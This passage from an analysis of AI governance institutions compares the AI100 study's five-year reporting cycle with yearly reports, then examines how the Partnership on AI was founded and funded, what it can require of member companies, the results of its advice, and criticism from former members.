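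### What a five-year interval gains and loses

AI100 describes its method as answering the same questions "anew in a changed world", but the panel's membership also changes between reports. Julie Shah of MIT was the only person to sit on both of the first two panels, and Toby Walsh sat on the second and third. Differences between two panels' answers therefore reflect both developments in AI and who was on each panel.

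AI100 has partly dealt with this by revisiting earlier work. It published the 2016 overview with annotations from 2021, and the 2026 panel compared events with the previous panel's assessments. More overlap in panel membership would also help.

The wording of the forecasts is a greater obstacle. None of the standing questions asks for a probability, and without one it is hard to say how wrong a panel was. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, cannot be applied to a phrase like "soon be commonplace" because it requires a probability. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Suppose the 2016 panel had given an 80 per cent chance that self-driving cars would make most car journeys in a typical North American city by 2030. If that did not happen, the panel would score 0.64,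 while someone who had said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

The main drawback of the five-year interval is that the latest AI100 report is two and a half years old on average, compared with six months for a yearly publication. The second report came out in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the next did not appear until almost four years after that release. By then the European Union had already passed its AI Act.

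Between the 2021 and 2026 reports, AI100's leaders published *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which set out ten priorities for research, policy and practice. Horvitz wrote it with the Standing Committee's past chair, current chair and chair-elect. But four people can write a paper much faster than a panel can agree on a report, and this paper did not answer the standing questions.

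The AI Index, a yearly statistical report that AI100 helped start in 2017, fills more of the gap. The 2026 edition has nine chapters, including ones on the economy, medicine, education and public opinion. In April 2026, seven months before Wooldridge's panel criticised the state of AI governance, Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) warned that the systems for governing and evaluating AI were "falling dangerously behind". Stanford HAI now tracks some things more than once a year, and its *Inside the AI Index* links to an article about dashboards that follow AI's effect on employment.

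Yearly statistics answer some of the standing questions better than others. They can show how investment or test scores have changed, but someone still has to judge which dangers are most pressing. None of the Index's nine chapters is devoted to warfare or loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* covers severe risks every year and checks its own earlier expectations. Its 2026 edition found that progress since January 2025 had largely followed the rapid course described in the previous edition.

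With both of these available, a government that needs current information has little reason to wait for AI100. AI100's longer interval is more useful for studying how expert opinion changes. Two consecutive yearly reports might show only a small shift in how researchers regard the risk of losing control of AI. AI100's 2016 panel called superhuman machines probably impossible, while its 2026 panel reported that risks from science fiction had begun to emerge.

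## The Partnership on AI: a body funded by the companies it advises

On 28 September 2016, four weeks after AI100 published its first report, five competing technology companies launched the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society (PAI), a non-profit that would study the effects of AI and recommend good practice. The companies were Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft. Unlike AI100, which is funded by a gift from one couple, PAI got its money from the companies it meant to advise and gave them half the seats on its board.

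### Horvitz's part in the founding

The companies' representatives were Ralf Herbrich (Amazon), Yann LeCun (Facebook), Greg Corrado (Google), Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind), Francesca Rossi (IBM) and Horvitz (Microsoft). Conn (2016) reported in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* that Horvitz and Suleyman would co-chair PAI until it had a full board.

Horvitz was in the talks before the launch, according to Stanford University's *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of a New York Times article from the start of September 2016. By then the companies were circulating a memorandum, and DeepMind had asked to take part separately from Google. An IBM executive, Guruduth Banavar, told WRVO (2016) that the companies had been talking informally "for many years". The idea therefore seems to have come from several people, unlike AI100, which Horvitz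 conceived himself.

Horvitz's best-documented contribution is to PAI's founding principles. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016), he recalled that he felt free to make decisions for Microsoft while the drafts went back and forth. He thought lawyers at other companies were checking what the words meant for business. He did not think anyone felt the final wording was a compromise.

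Horvitz took Microsoft's seat on the Partnership's first full board in January 2017 and became its chair. He was still a director around 2021, when Rebecca Finlay took over running the Partnership. By 2024 Jerremy Holland of Apple was chair, and the Partnership announced that year that Horvitz's term as a director had ended. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, joined the board in the same round of appointments.

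### What PAI can require of a company

PAI is a multi-stakeholder body, in which companies, campaign groups, academics and others share in governance and deliberations. The founders modelled it on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and human rights groups work together on privacy and free expression. Independent assessors periodically examine the Initiative's member companies, but PAI did not copy this feature.

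Members "endeavor to uphold" the eight principles in Partnership on AI's *Tenets*. They promise, among other things, to listen to the public, to support open research on AI's effects, and to make AI systems that people can understand. Most of the principles are too general to break. The most specific commitment is to oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. Statt, in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, pointed out at the launch that this appeared to cover automated weapons and surveillance, but could not see how PAI would keep a member from taking such contracts. Suleyman replied that PAI was not there to police anyone.

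The companies pledged an undisclosed sum over several years. Horvitz told Xconomy that PAI would nonetheless be "fiercely independent", because people from outside the companies would balance the board. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, described a planned board of ten, five of them from the founding companies.

It had grown to twelve by 27 January 2017, when PAI announced its first full board. Apple had joined, represented by Tom Gruber, who worked on its voice assistant, Siri. PAI called Apple a founding member and said it had collaborated since before the launch, though according to Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* it had at first declined to sign up. Six directors came from outside the founding companies. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence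 research group* (2017) quotes PAI's list:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI, then a non-profit
- Subbarao Kambhampati of AAAI and Arizona State University
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman, an economist at the Peterson Institute

Membership was open to any technology company, research group or non-profit. Terah Lyons, PAI's first executive director, told Congress that each working group had one chair from a company and one from a non-profit, and that partners would contribute to PAI's decisions but "never individually dictate" them. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018), she also acknowledged that much of the work was voluntary, which was harder for a small charity than for Google, and said that PAI was still developing a programme of support.

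| Body | What it produces | What it can require of a company |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby group | Pressure on lawmakers on behalf of its members | Membership fees |
| Standards body | Technical specifications | Nothing by itself, though a law or a customer may insist on compliance |
| Regulator | Binding rules | Compliance, with fines or a ban for those who refuse |
| PAI | Research and recommended practices | Nothing beyond the terms of membership |

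The distinction between PAI and a lobby group is the least clear of these. Lyons told Congress that PAI does not lobby, but it does try to influence laws. It also helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. This may be its most promising way to influence companies that would ignore a recommendation, since a company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

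### The case for acting before the law does

The founders had defensive reasons for creating PAI as well as public-spirited ones. Horvitz told reporters that an "echo chamber of anxiety" about AI had helped prompt its creation. He had similarly worried in the framing memo that public fears could hold back useful research. People in the industry were also concerned that regulators might act first.

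The better argument for the Partnership was that it could act sooner than legislators and combine different kinds of knowledge. David Kenny of IBM said that policies often "lag the technologies". Engineers know what their systems do, while civil liberties lawyers and community groups are more likely to know whom the systems hurt. If these groups can agree on good practice, companies can start following it while legislators are still working out definitions. In Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft created a partnership*, Rossi said that the work mattered more than the companies' competitive concerns.

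Whether companies will act on that depends on the costs. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs each of two rivals $3 million and earns each $5 million in goodwill. If only one adopts it, that company also loses $4 million in sales to the other and ends up $2 million worse off, so neither will adopt it alone. If both adopt it, each gains $2 million. A body like PAI can help by getting rivals to act together.

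The agreement is fragile, though. A company that drops the safeguard while its rival keeps it loses the goodwill but gains the $4 million in sales, more than the $2 million it had. A regulator can prevent this with a fine of more than $2 million. PAI can only appeal to the company's conscience or embarrass it. PAI is therefore likely to do best with safeguards that cost little, or where companies mainly lack a shared idea of what to do, and worst where good practice means giving up a profitable product.

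### What came of PAI's advice

PAI published its first major policy report, on risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice, in April 2019. These programs estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. The report listed ten requirements for courts and governments to consider before using such tools, and found that existing tools largely failed to meet them.

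The work began as a statement on a California bill to replace cash bail with a system that relied more on these tools. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member, gave an inside account in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame and several colleagues opposed the tools outright and objected that PAI's draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. PAI then added, in what Ochigame called a "meek concession", that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

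PAI took a firmer line in 2020, when it argued that the US Bureau of Prisons should not use PATTERN, a tool that helped the bureau decide whom to release early during the pandemic. PAI rarely reveals which members contributed to its policy papers, so it is hard to say which companies agreed to any of this. The advice also could not have changed the founding companies' own conduct much, since, as Ochigame noted, none of the major firms in PAI sold tools for pretrial decisions. California voters rejected the bail law in a referendum in November 2020.

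The 2023 framework on synthetic media dealt directly with what companies do. It asks those who build, use or distribute tools that generate images, audio and video to obtain consent and to disclose that the material is artificial. Ten organisations backed it at the start. According to *Progress Through Partnership*, Partnership on AI's timeline of its first decade, sixteen organisations had reported on how they applied it by the end of 2024, including Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

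Named companies agreed to a specific text and then publicly described what they did with it, which is more than most voluntary codes achieve. But the companies wrote the case studies themselves, so the studies are evidence that they had thought about disclosure, and weaker evidence that they would have behaved differently without PAI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity may prove a more important, if less direct, result. It produces a technical standard for recording where a picture or video came from, and PAI credits conversations among its members in 2019 with inspiring the coalition.

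PAI has followed up most systematically on its 2023 guidance for deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It reviewed more than 150 documents to assess 13 developers' progress on four practices: sharing information on how people use their models, supporting research on the models' effects on society, reporting incidents, and sharing user feedback. Smith (2026) reported in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that several leading developers were working out what to share and how, while the rest were slow. The public now knows more about usage and possible effects on jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

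This fits the argument from costs quite well. Usage figures can be good publicity, whereas a company that reports its own serious incidents may look worse than a rival that doesn't. PAI may not have caused the leaders' progress. Only seven of the 13 developers are listed as PAI partners for 2025, and the other six include Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. Comparing the two groups would test PAI's influence better than looking at the progress of all 13 together.

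The clearest case of a company adopting PAI's advice concerns a less prominent subject, the treatment of workers who label data for AI systems. PAI published recommendations on this in 2021, and Google DeepMind adopted them the next year. Better terms for these workers cost DeepMind something but did not require it to give up a product.

PAI's record on speed is mixed. It published its guidance on synthetic media and foundation models before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. But its first working groups did not start until 2018, and it was slower than some city governments on facial recognition. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had restricted their own use of the technology by the end of 2019, while PAI never took a position on whether anyone should use it.

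### Credit without obligation

Facial recognition also led to PAI's most public loss of a member, when the international digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020. The group had joined about a year earlier, and warned at the time in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

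In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI. Access Now had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI would never support one.

In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Lyons answered that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had made some incremental changes, such as Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also cited work on fairness but would not name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact,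 and that it could still help members debate the question with good evidence.

Her plea for time was reasonable in 2020, and some of the later work on synthetic media supports it. Her answer on facial recognition is less convincing. PAI took a stand against PATTERN, where its major companies had no product to lose, but took none on facial recognition, where Amazon and Microsoft were well-known vendors and the ACLU, another member, was campaigning for bans. Two cases are too few to show a general tendency, and a body that works by consensus will struggle with any question that divides its members this much. But for a campaigner, the result is the same whether the companies blocked a position or PAI never tried to reach one.

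In the essay, Ochigame also distinguished three possibilities for a technology: no legal regulation, moderate regulation that calls for technical adjustments, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans its use. Ochigame argued that technology companies can accept the first two, and that the talk of "ethical AI" they fund diverts attention from the third. Academic and charitable members lend such efforts respectability. One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote in an email, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

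That is too strong as a description of the board, where people from outside the companies held half the seats, including one from the ACLU. It is more accurate about bargaining power. A company that leaves takes its money with it, while a charity that leaves can damage PAI's reputation but has no leverage over the companies. Ochigame was not a neutral witness, having volunteered for a group that wants to abolish prisons, but the essay quotes emails from people with less reason to be hostile. Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, complained privately that PAI would "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that did not work well, though he kept the lab in PAI.

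The essay is less persuasive on motive. Ito told colleagues that Suleyman had meant PAI to be "much more substantive" when he was setting it up, and nothing in the essay suggests that Horvitz intended it as a shield against regulation. But PAI could serve as one whatever its founders wanted. In practice, that depends on whether legislators treat its recommendations as a substitute for law or as a draft of it. The European code of practice is an example of their use as a draft.

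### PAI at ten

PAI had more than 150 partners in over 20 countries when it held its tenth-anniversary forum in Geneva in July 2026. Finlay is still its chief executive. In March 2026 Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, succeeded Holland as chair. The board has kept its original balance. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, from before August 2025, lists 18 directors, nine of them from companies if the BBC counts as a public body.

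PAI's income has also become more balanced, with companies providing 53 per cent of revenue and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). PAI therefore depends less on its founders than it did in 2016, though it could hardly maintain its present size if the companies withdrew.

PAI's membership lacks some leading AI companies and some prominent advocacy groups. Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in 2018 as PAI's first Chinese member but had left by mid-2020, and no leading Chinese AI developer is on the 2025 partner list. Anthropic is also absent, although Amodei, who now runs it, sat on PAI's first board. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a separate industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on the safety of the most advanced models. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights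 Watch all belonged to PAI in 2020 but are not on the 2025 list. The ACLU and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the big technology companies, remain members.

PAI's current work covers AI agents, employment, the use of AI inside large companies, and AI's effects on human relationships. In its main new project, PAI is trying to find out whether promises about responsible AI have changed anything. When Partnership on AI (2026) announced the project in July, Finlay said that the responsible AI field has principles but lacks proof.

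Under the project, organisations will record their actions and results in a Global AI Progress Hub, which PAI plans to open to the public in spring 2027. An annual report will then assess whether those actions are working, using a method that people outside PAI will help design. This could supply some of the pressure PAI has lacked, because a company finds it harder to abandon a safeguard quietly once its record is public. But participation is voluntary, and the companies with the worst records have the least reason to take part.
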